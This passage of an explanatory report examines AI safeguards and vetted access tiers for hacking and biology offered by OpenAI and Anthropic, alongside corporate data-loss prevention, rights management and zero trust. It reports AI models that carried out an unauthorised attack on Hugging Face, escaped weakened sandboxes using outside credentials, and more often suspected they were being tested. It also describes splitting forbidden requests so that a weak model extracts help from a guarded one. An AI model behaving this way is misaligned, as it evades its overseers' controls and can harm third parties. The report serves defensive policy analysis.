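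All these defences reduce users' privacy somewhat. The provider has to keep conversations and compare them with other users' conversations, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A store of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts would include many of the ones they least want others to read. An honest user may also get a refusal because of what other people asked, and the provider can't fully explain it without revealing those people's requests. Deleting conversations after a week would reduce the harm, but an attacker could then wait a week between pieces.

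### Does the user already know the answer?

A user who can split a forbidden request into the right parts may already know most of the answer, in which case the model adds little. Glukhov and colleagues accept this as a limit on mosaic prompts. For example, someone who asks for a recipe one letter at a time, in the right order, must already have the recipe.

The experiments suggest that splitting takes much less knowledge than that. In the 2025 biology tests, the model that split the questions could barely beat guessing when it answered them itself. For the 2026 tests, Sun and colleagues chose a local model that couldn't complete the tasks alone. It still produced working pieces and joined them correctly for 262 of 491 tasks. The weak model that directed GPT-5.2 had solved none of the hacking exercises alone, although it had a tool that checked whether each exercise was solved. Hackers often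 get such feedback, but someone following a poison recipe doesn't.

The objection is stronger for attackers who already have a capable model. When the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-7B with stronger open models, help from GPT-5 raised Qwen2.5-72B from 68% to 78% and left Qwen3-235B at 73%. Llama 3.1-405B rose from 34% to 71%, but it had refused some of the questions when asked directly. As open models improve, splitting questions for a guarded model should matter less for knowledge of this kind, because attackers will be able to ask an unguarded model instead.

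How much a user learns is also a poor guide to how much harm follows. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes measuring the danger of a set of answers by how much they add to what the user already believed. This is a sensible way to compare filters, but a small gain can matter more to an expert than a large one to a beginner. A chemist who has narrowed a missing temperature to eight possibilities needs only three bits to complete the recipe, while a beginner could learn thousands of bits of background chemistry and still not be able to make anything.

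## Why did security move from inspecting content to controlling access?

An insurance firm's mail scanner can't read a spreadsheet that an employee has encrypted, and if she sends nine records at a time, her emails look like ordinary work. From the early 2000s, companies added controls that depended less on recognising sensitive data in outgoing messages. They put software on employees' devices, encrypted individual documents, and began to check each request for data before granting it. These measures overlapped in time. Companies adopted them partly because inspection had failed, but also because staff had started working from home and companies had started keeping their data in other firms' data centres.

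### Inspecting data on the device

Endpoint control enforces rules on the user's own device, where data is still readable. The software sits between other programs and the operating system. On Windows it can use a minifilter, a small low-level program that runs whenever another program reads or writes a file. Herrera Montano and colleagues describe one design that blocks all writing to external storage. It also tracks which programs have read a file in the classified folder and stops them from writing anything afterwards. An employee who has opened the customer list in Excel may then be unable to save an ordinary budget from the same session. The old "high water mark" rule caused much the same inconvenience.

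Commercial products are less drastic because they also look at the content. They can let an employee print the budget or copy it to a thumb drive, but not the customer list. The software reads a file before the browser encrypts it, so the firm can see what an employee uploads without intercepting TLS.

Thumb drives were already a serious gap. *Beyond data loss prevention* (Burlend, 2017) describes a leak at Europol, the European Union's police agency, in which a staff member copied 700 pages about terrorist groups to a USB stick. The pages ended up on a personal storage device at home, which was open to the internet without a password. Endpoint software could have blocked the copy to the USB stick. A firm can also allow only approved drives or fill the USB ports with epoxy resin, though Burlend considers physical blocks impractical for thousands of machines.

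The software protects only the devices it runs on. If the employee can open the customer list on her own tablet, the firm has no program there to stop her from leaking it. The firm could require one, but Burlend lists a common objection from staff, that the firm might then see their private photos and messages. Even on company machines, the products Hauer compared had gaps. RSA's suite did not support Linux. McAfee acknowledged that its Windows plugin did not load in safe mode, a reduced mode meant for repairs, so its web rules and some of its email rules did not work there.

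People with administrator rights can often switch protection off. One answer is to run the inspection underneath the operating system, in a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), where it can search the computer's memory for sensitive data. Herrera Montano and colleagues note that this takes a lot of memory and processing power, which makes it hard to justify on every laptop in a company.

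A phone camera defeats all of these designs because the photograph never passes through the computer. If the employee displays 50 customers at a time, she can copy all 4,000 in 80 photographs, which take about 13 minutes at ten seconds each. Hauer adds that a person can read over a colleague's shoulder or sit down at an unlocked computer, and that an authorised user who opens confidential data outside the office breaks no rule the software could enforce. She suspects that vendors design for the "dumbest assumable user" and thinks they should design for the cleverest.

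### Locking the document itself

Rights management encrypts a document so that only named people can open it, and limits whether they can copy, print or forward it. The protection stays with the file when it leaves the company's devices. Microsoft introduced its Rights Management Services in 2003, and *How to Break Microsoft Rights Management Services* (Grothe, Mainka and colleagues, 2016) traces how a Word document passes through the system. Suppose Nadia, a director at the insurance firm, writes a memo on the Harlow takeover and wants Tom to read it but not print or edit it.

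1. Nadia's copy of Word creates a random key and encrypts the memo with it.
2. Word writes a publishing licence, which contains her name, the key, and a list of who may do what. It encrypts the licence so that only the firm's rights server can read it, signs it with Nadia's own key, and stores it inside the file. She can now send the file by any route.
3. Tom opens the file. His copy of Word sends the licence to the server, along with a certificate that identifies his account.
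4. The server decrypts the licence and checks whether Tom is on the list. If he is, it sends back a use licence with the key and his rights, encrypted so that only his account can read it. The private key for his account sits on his computer under encryption that depends on his login password.
5. Word decrypts the memo, displays it, and disables printing, copying and editing.

If Nadia sends the memo to a stranger by mistake, the stranger's request fails at step 4 and the file stays scrambled. An ordinary mail scanner would have had to recognise the memo before it left, but here the memo is protected even if the firm fails to recognise it.

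Revocation is less certain. Herrera Montano and colleagues write that rights management lets an organisation immediately deny access to any file, wherever it is. In Microsoft's system, that depends on how long a stored use licence is set to last, which can be anywhere from one day to forever. Word has to contact the server the first time Tom opens the memo, but it can then store his licence so that he can read the memo offline. If the licence lasts 30 days and the firm dismisses Tom the morning after he gets it, he can keep reading the memo for another 29. With a one-day limit he loses access by the next day, but so does a colleague who is offline for two days.

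### What the lock doesn't enforce

Grothe and colleagues wrote a program that turned a view-only Word document into an unprotected one. It needed no administrator rights, only the right to view the document, the lowest the system can grant. A second version changed the text of a protected document so that the changes appeared to be the original author's. Both attacks also worked against Microsoft's cloud version.

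The weakness lies in step 5. To show Tom the memo, the computer in front of him must hold the key, and only Word's own restrictions keep him from printing it. Microsoft told the researchers that limits on printing or editing, for people allowed to read a document, were "not guaranteed by cryptography or other hard technical means". Encryption does enforce the limit on who can view a document. The researchers state that someone without the right to view it could not get past the protection, even with full control of a computer. They also say that digital signatures on the content would prevent the forged edits.

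Rights management reliably controls who can read a document but only discourages readers from passing it on. The researchers left photographs and screenshots out of their analysis because such leaks don't scale. That is reasonable for a file server with a million documents, but someone can easily photograph a two-page memo or 80 screens of customer records with a phone.

The server that issues the licences also becomes a target, as the interception appliances did. According to *AD Rights Management Service (Part 2)*, a post by the security company Huntress, an intruder who steals the server's main key gains permanent access to everything the service protects, for every user. The post's title includes the word "unrotatable", meaning that the firm can't simply replace the key.

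Rights management has also been awkward to adopt. The survey by Herrera Montano and colleagues cites complaints that it is hard or impossible to fit into some organisations' systems and relies on plugins for other programs. If a firm's claims software can't open protected files, the firm has to leave the files that software uses unprotected. A mail scanner also can't read protected attachments unless the firm gives it permission to open them.

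Another approach avoids giving users the file. Grothe and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which a trusted server keeps the document and sends the user only a picture of it. For teams that handle payment cards or classified papers, Burlend similarly recommends terminals that store nothing. The user can still photograph the screen but can't copy the file itself. With the data on a server, the firm mainly has to decide whom the server should let in.

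### Giving up the trusted network

For a long time companies decided who could access their systems largely by location. A firewall separated the office network from the internet, and anyone who had logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of systems. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US government's 2020 guide to the subject, compares this to an airport, where passengers pass one security check and everyone in the departure area is then trusted. An intruder who gets through that one check can move from machine to machine without facing another.

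The Jericho Forum was the first prominent group to campaign against this arrangement. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes it as a temporary organisation, active from 2003 to 2013, that heralded a new way of thinking. The Forum called the disappearance of the network boundary "de-perimeterisation". Its *Jericho Architecture* slides list Pfizer, Rolls-Royce, Shell and Unilever among its members in 2005, companies that bought security products rather than selling them.

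The Jericho Forum's "commandments" (2007) told companies that central protection was becoming less effective and that the change would happen in their "corporate lifetime". The complaint was partly about inspection. Microsoft's *The "De-perimeterization" of Networks*, which draws on the forum's arguments, mentions the growing number of programs that bypassed firewall restrictions. It also mentions malicious software that arrived by web or email, which hardly any company could block. Business partners also wanted direct connections to each other's systems, so a single boundary no longer fit the way companies worked.

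In October 2013 Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced on behalf of The Open Group, an industry standards body, that the forum's work was done because the industry accepted de-perimeterisation as a fact. The industry's practice lagged far behind its opinion.

Google was one of the companies that acted on the idea. According to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), Google began to rethink how its employees and their devices reached internal applications after the Operation Aurora attack of 2009. Ward and Beyer explain that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has fairly easy access to a company's privileged intranet. Google therefore stopped relying on a perimeter and moved its corporate applications to the internet, where employees face the same checks in the office as in a café.

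Those checks need an accurate list of devices. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that combined more than 15 sources of data and took in about three million changes a day. Software used this inventory to assign every device a trust tier, and each application required a minimum tier. A laptop that had been offline and lacked minor updates dropped to a middle tier and lost access to some applications. One with a critical flaw could reach only the services that would repair it. Google could also act before a device requested access, as when it denied access to phones that might have had Stagefright, a serious Android flaw.

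### One request through a zero-trust system

John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, coined the name "zero trust" for this approach. A zero-trust system decides each request for a resource based on identity, device and context, and does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. NIST's guide assigns the decision to a policy decision point and the opening or closing of the connection to a policy enforcement point.

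Suppose the insurance employee is working from home on the firm's laptop at ten on a Tuesday morning and asks the claims system for the record of a customer whose claim she is handling.

1. A gateway in front of the claims system receives her request. This is the enforcement point. It holds the request and refers it to the decision point.
2. The first part of the decision point, the policy engine, gathers what the firm knows. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide to building such systems, mentions the user's identity and role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the data, the location and whether the behaviour is usual.
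3. The engine approves the request and logs its decision. The second part, the policy administrator, creates a credential for this session and tells the gateway to open the connection.
4. The gateway monitors the session and closes it when she finishes, or earlier if the engine withdraws its approval.

If she then wants to use the payroll system, the process starts again, because access to one resource does not give her access to another. The table shows how the firm might treat her first request if one thing changed. The laptop rules follow Google's examples, and the others are invented.

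| What changes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Open the record |
| The laptop lacks a minor update | Open the record without the customer's bank details |
| The laptop lacks a critical security update | Connect only to the repair service |
| Someone has reported the laptop stolen | Refuse everything |
| She asks for all 4,000 records at once | Refuse, or ask her manager |
| She intends to sell the record | Open the record |

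The last row shows the main limit of the design. The firm has checked who is asking, with what, and from where, but it can't tell from these checks what she will do with the answer. NIST concedes that a malicious insider, or an attacker with valid credentials, may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach, and gives the example of a personnel employee with access to the staff database. Unusual behaviour can give such a person away. But if claims handlers normally open 30 records a day, she can collect all 4,000 in 134 working days, or about six months, without looking unusual.

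Controlling access makes a stolen password much less damaging than it used to be. A thief who steals a claims handler's password and laptop gets only that handler's access, not access to the whole network. NIST expects attackers to respond by targeting the accounts with the most valuable access.

An attack or a cloud provider's mistake can also take the policy engine offline and lock everyone out, which NIST warns could stop an entire enterprise from functioning. Smaller failures are more common. Osborn and colleagues report that typing errors and swapped parts in the device inventory sometimes locked people out, and that as exceptions built up, it became harder to explain to employees why the system had refused them. Google gave every exception an owner and an expiry date, which is better than the insurance firm's practice of exempting hospitals and lawyers indefinitely.

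NIST limits the tenets of zero trust to staff and partner organisations. An organisation can't impose its internal policies on the general public, whose devices it doesn't manage, though it can apply some of them to registered customers. Companies that offer vetted access to AI models face the same limit.

### How far has zero trust spread, and does it work?

Most claims about zero trust come from companies that sell it. Google's *A new approach to enterprise security* reports that most of the company's staff use BeyondCorp, its version of zero trust, every day, and Google also offers BeyondCorp to customers. The best independent evidence comes from the US government, which has urged its agencies in this direction since before 2010. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviews the agencies' progress.

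Federal agencies' record on zero trust is mixed. GAO examined 24 large business computing programmes at the Department of Defense and found that four had no plan for reaching zero trust by the department's 2027 deadline. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) calls for improvements to a federal programme that supplies agencies with monitoring tools, which NIST lists among the sources a policy engine draws on. A policy engine that works from poor information about devices will make poor decisions, as Google found with its inventory. GAO also audited the Secret Service and made a recommendation meant to give managers a single view of the agency's scattered zero-trust work.

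Guidehouse, a consultancy, reviewed official reports and surveys from 2024 to 2026 and found that agencies had made progress but large parts of them were still at an early stage. A consultancy has a reason to stress unfinished work, but the audits show the same pattern. Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice* surveyed 275 federal technology and security leaders. Of these, 13% said they enforced security policy consistently across applications, devices, cloud services and AI agents, and 11% had fully brought AI into their zero-trust systems.

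These figures measure adoption, not how many break-ins zero trust prevented or how much smaller the remaining ones became. Those effects would be hard to measure because organisations that adopt zero trust tend to replace their passwords, laptops and monitoring at the same time. Osborn and colleagues do report one benefit at Google, where a larger share of devices had the latest security updates because the checks forced the company to keep accurate records. Limiting each account's reach plausibly also limits the damage a thief can do, but the size of that effect is unknown.

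### Did companies stop inspecting content?

Access control has not replaced content inspection. Even NIST's zero trust guide says that an organisation should inspect and log the traffic on its network. It says that network tools may be unable to read some of that traffic, "possibly the majority", and suggests studying addresses and traffic patterns instead. It also predicts that most organisations will run zero trust alongside their old perimeter defences.

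Microsoft was still extending its DLP products in 2025 and 2026, adding controls for files that its software can't scan and for scans that fail. It has also started restricting AI agents with the confidentiality labels that companies made for DLP. The main change is where inspection happens. DLP software now often runs on the device, in the mail service or inside a cloud storage service, where the text is readable. In 2017, Burlend was already describing products that connected directly to cloud storage through its programming interface.

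Access controls also miss some leaks that only inspection can catch. A council employee who is entitled to read a file on a child in care can pass every zero-trust check and still email it to the wrong address. Rights management would keep the recipient from reading the file only if someone had protected it beforehand.

Mistakes of this kind are common enough to be expensive. Burlend lists ten fines that Britain's data protection regulator issued between 2011 and 2016 in cases involving email. Nine were for leaks and totalled £930,250, including £180,000 paid by a hospital trust that revealed the email addresses of more than 700 users of an HIV service. The tenth was a £30,000 fine for a newspaper group that emailed readers about how to vote.

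Burlend argues that a rule against emailing personal data could have prevented one council's £120,000 fine. As he states it, the rule would be unworkable, because councils have to email personal data to hospitals, schools and courts all day. A warning is more realistic. He describes a window that appears when a user is about to break a rule, explains the problem, and lets them cancel, mark the warning as a false alarm with a comment, or carry on. This takes an honest user a few seconds and gives someone who has picked the wrong recipient a chance to notice. But people who see such warnings every few minutes will stop reading them, so even this measure needs a low false-positive rate.

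People in the field have long thought that DLP mainly stops accidents. Hauer cites a 2012 book that reached this conclusion about industrial products, and the Swiss tests of 2015 and Cornelissen's comparison, both described earlier, also suggested it. Buyers have not always agreed. Hauer reports that sales rose sharply after Edward Snowden and others took documents from their employers, although Snowden was an insider with legitimate access, the kind of person these products are worst at stopping.

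DLP may still deter some insiders and help catch others, because its logs record what people did with data they were allowed to see. Burlend gives the example of an employee who resigns and whose printing jumps from about 20 documents a week to 80. A rule that combines the resignation with the jump should produce few alerts, and most of them will be worth investigating.

His other example works less well. A call centre agrees on how many customer records an employee normally opens in a shift, and the software raises an alert when somebody goes 10% above that number. Suppose the normal number is 50 and ordinary shifts vary with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 40 and 60. About 31% of ordinary shifts would then exceed the alert threshold of 55. A centre with 200 staff would get about 62 alerts a day from people who had simply answered more calls than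 usual. If the firm raised the threshold to 80, three standard deviations above normal, it would expect a false alert about once every four days, but it would also miss an employee who takes 20 extra records a day.

The analysts who read the alerts can be insider threats too. Burlend recommends that no analyst be able to dismiss alerts about himself, and that the team's manager receive a weekly list of the ten employees with the most alerts.

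The number of thefts such monitoring deters is unknown, because nobody can count the people who considered taking a file and decided against it. Monitoring also reduces trust, which Hauer takes seriously because employees who feel watched may come to resent the rules and look for ways around them. She adds that the law may require an employer to tell staff about permanent monitoring and get their consent. This requirement doesn't weaken deterrence, because monitoring can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it.

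## What do AI access tiers control, and what do they miss?

An employer can install DLP software on its staff's laptops, but a chatbot provider has no such control over its users' devices. It can still decide whom to serve and how strict the safeguards are for each user. An access tier reserves a more capable model, or looser safeguards, for vetted users. Most of the tiers described here concern hacking, because a company testing its own defences needs much the same help as a criminal attacking them. Anthropic also runs a tier for biology.

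### From structured access to tiers

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative to releasing AI systems openly. Anyone who downloads a model can modify it, for example by training away its refusals. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and lets people use it without giving them a copy. The developer has to restrict what people can do with the model and prevent them from altering or reverse engineering it to get around those restrictions. Shevlane argued that this works best through a cloud service.

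Rights management has to send a key to the reader's computer, but structured access lets people query a model that stays in the provider's data centre.

A provider that wants to treat users differently must first find out who they are. By April 2025, OpenAI had begun to check the identity of organisations that used its API. Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), objected that the check verified organisations and not individual users.

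OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a pilot that began in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals on hacking requests, and a few organisations got more permissive models. OpenAI later added more tiers and reserved a specially trained model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that in June the company released one model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

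### How a tier changes the filter's task

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day for working attack code, 9,900 from penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses, and 100 from criminals. Both groups use the same words, so no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. Without tiers, the provider has to answer both groups or refuse both. A vetted tier changes this in four steps.

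1. Testers apply, and the provider checks who they are and what they do. Suppose that 80% of the testers' requests now come from approved accounts.
2. The provider loosens the filter for those accounts, so 7,920 legitimate requests get an answer.
3. The public filter now receives only 1,980 legitimate requests of this kind. The provider can refuse them all at a fifth of the former cost to testers.
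4. The provider monitors the approved accounts, because the loosened filter won't stop a criminal who gets in. Suppose that five of the criminals' requests come through accounts they have stolen or obtained by lying.

| Policy | Testers' requests refused | Criminals' requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse everyone | 9,900 | 0 |
| Refuse the public, answer approved accounts | 1,980 | 5 |

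The last policy looks much better than the other two, but the five is an optimistic guess. A criminal with one approved account can use it to get all 100 requests answered. The provider then has only a record of whose account they came from, which may not identify the sender.

The smaller volume does help with monitoring. Suppose the provider judges each account's whole history, catches 90% of the criminals' five requests and wrongly flags 1% of the testers' 7,920. It gets about 84 alarms a day, and four or five of them are correct. At two minutes each, one person can check them all in under three hours, whereas the public traffic in the earlier example needed 42 people.

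A provider could make its public filter stricter if doing so would block fewer honest users. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with this. On the RemoteExploitBench test, Astra refused every task even for users in the lower of OpenAI's two tiers, while the specialised GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

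Anthropic has loosened its public filter while opening its access tiers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public model could look for software flaws but not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Programmers using Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the hacking safeguards than with Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked about 60% fewer hacking requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but a fall in blocks can't confirm that, as was also the case with its new biology classifiers in August.

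The paired models also give a rough measure of how much a public filter reduces performance for honest users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model, but when Fable's safeguards blocked a task, Anthropic passed it to a weaker model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI reorganised its access scheme under the name Daybreak in August 2026, when many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems and research into new flaws.

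The two tiers loosen different controls. OpenAI's filters may block a request, or the model may refuse it because of its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI compared the two on its own set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits.

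| Model and tier | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here because the model itself still refused, so a provider can't always create a permissive tier by switching off a filter. The test was not designed to measure Blue's value for routine defensive work and is a poor guide to it.

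Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for hacking, which means it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got Astra first and paying customers were to follow within days. The public version can do defensive tasks, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes, but OpenAI keeps the most powerful hacking functions for trusted testers.

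By the end of November, Blue no longer did much for users who wanted the strongest models. According to OpenAI's programme guide, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. On Astra it does so only for people whose organisation also holds Red, and it has no effect on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November and also rated critical, needs a separate approval on top of Red.

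Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, but OpenAI accepts only organisations for Red, with a few exceptions. Individuals must pass a government ID check. Organisations describe their security work and say which account they will use. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

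After approval, some safeguards loosen only when an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects and, in the Codex app, the user also switches it on. This protects against a careless colleague or an agent that reads planted instructions on a web page while doing another job. OpenAI also forbids customers from building Daybreak into products for their own customers. Other safeguards and the usage rules still apply.

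OpenAI places controls on approved accounts as well as on applicants. Since 1 September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must send requests from approved internet addresses. GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

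If an organisation breaks the programme's terms, OpenAI's remedies include imposing further limits and taking legal action. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over the breach, and the usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. A large bank can accept this liability more easily than a firm of four testers.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic had a single level of vetted access for hacking work until October 2026, when it introduced three. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can apply for each.

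| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

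All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the least restricted version of Anthropic's current top model. An independent researcher can therefore use it for defensive work, whereas OpenAI gives the same person Astra with ordinary safeguards. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), or the mass destruction of data.

An individual needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access also requires evidence of purpose. A large testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its services publicly and employ two certified testers. It also has to supply a recent contract, report or client reference with the confidential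 parts removed. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government.

Applicants must also attest to security measures, which for Red Team Access include background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant login methods. Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules automatically. If an organisation using the API exceeds its seat limit, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer accepts long-lived API keys, which a thief can copy and use from anywhere.

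On the Team plan, which is meant for smaller groups, approval covers every user. A firm of 40 with two security staff would therefore have 38 other accounts with loosened safeguards, and stealing any one of them would give a thief the same access.

Anthropic requires customers to let it keep data so it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It can review, narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and those who don't qualify for a high tier may still get a lower one.

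Approval for hacking doesn't loosen the safeguards on biology, which limits what someone could do with a stolen account. Scientists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards meant for research and development, and keeps all of the model's other safeguards in place. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the programme as recently expanded. The September announcement didn't list the evidence a scientist needs to supply, so outsiders can judge the checks for hackers much better than those for biologists.

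### Purpose is harder to check than identity

The strongest evidence in these applications is about who the applicant is. A provider can compare a passport with a face and look up a company in a register, but it can't easily tell whether the owner of a computer has agreed to an attack on it. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They make this promise only once, when they apply, and when a tester later names a target, the model receives only an address.

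The insurance employee would also pass if she moved to the firm's security team. Her identity, employer and need for the tool would all be real, but she could still use it against the rival firm where her friend works. Zero-trust checks have the same limit.

A vetted user may also be honest while her agent does something she didn't authorise. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Cyber kept to the approved targets 94.49% of the time without special instructions, and GPT-6 Cyber did so 99.93% of the time. Fortune reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face. Those models were under OpenAI's own control, so no check on customers could have prevented the attack.

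Anthropic measured a related tendency in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But both versions of the newer model expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

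### Do the tiers work?

Most of the published evidence is about how well the models find flaws. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox. Anthropic reports that an unnamed security firm confirmed a set of bugs found by Mythos 5.2 and that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of its predecessor. These claims come from the companies and their customers, but they are specific. They support the case for giving defenders such tools but don't show that the vetting keeps criminals out.

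Outside testers have examined other parts of the system. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two organisations to attack the public safeguards against hacking. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, ran OpenAI's Red models in a mock power plant, and OpenAI adjusted its safeguards afterwards. As the companies describe it, none of this work measures how often a provider approves a false applicant or how quickly it notices a stolen account.

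Neither company's programme guide gives the number of accounts suspended or the share of applicants rejected. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. It concedes on its application page that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", a limit that applies to any identity check. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts at misuse, but doesn't separate attempts by vetted users from those by the public.

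A provider could cheaply test its vetting by letting an outside group submit false applications and take over dummy approved accounts, then publishing how many applications got through and how long the accounts stayed open. Companies already hire people to send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Knowing that 2 in 100 false applications got through would be far more useful than a longer list of required documents.

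Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer. Specialized Access has no target. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. Actual waits may differ from these targets. Two days is reasonable for a firm that plans ahead, but a hospital that discovers a break-in on Friday evening would have to work through the weekend with the public model.

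The only available evidence about rejected applicants is a single complaint. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, someone reports being turned down after apparently passing the identity check. Support staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals. One complaint can't show how common such cases are, but the reply matches OpenAI's stated general policy that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it doesn't give details of individual decisions.

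### Who gets left out

The most capable tiers are closed to people who work alone. An independent researcher with ten years of published discoveries can't apply for Red Team Access, while a firm registered last year with two certified testers might get it. The companies require an organisation because it offers more to check, such as a registration, managed devices and colleagues who may notice misconduct, and has more to lose. But the rule screens for whether applicants work in an organisation more than for their skill or honesty.

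Some security researchers also say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can download open-weight models and run them without guardrails. This objection gets stronger as those models improve.

Both companies try to reach excluded defenders in other ways. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for people who secure open-source software, and OpenAI announced a $1 billion initiative for professionals who protect infrastructure such as water systems. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws.

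A small hospital can hire an approved testing firm if Anthropic has separately approved the firm to offer that service. The firm's staff operate the model and give the hospital only reports they have reviewed, much as a trusted server shows a user a picture of a document but keeps the file. This is probably the best option for organisations with no security staff, but it does little for an independent researcher, who wants to work with the model directly.

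Countries outside the United States have a different complaint, which is that they may be denied access or lose it later. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. Project Glasswing had been wider. In June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. That still probably left most countries without a member, though attackers can strike any of them. Access also depends on Washington. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that Anthropic had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. A foreign power company that builds its defence on such a model could lose it through a decision in which its own government has no say.

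Anthropic replied in September that it was working with the US government to admit more foreign partners as quickly as possible. There is also a security argument for starting small, since a provider can't recall an exploit once somebody has it. SecurityWeek reported that further expansion of Glasswing focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. But the countries with the weakest defences will often be least able to meet those requirements. Anthropic says most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access, so the sensible test of its promise is how many foreign operators get that tier.

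### Discretion and surveillance

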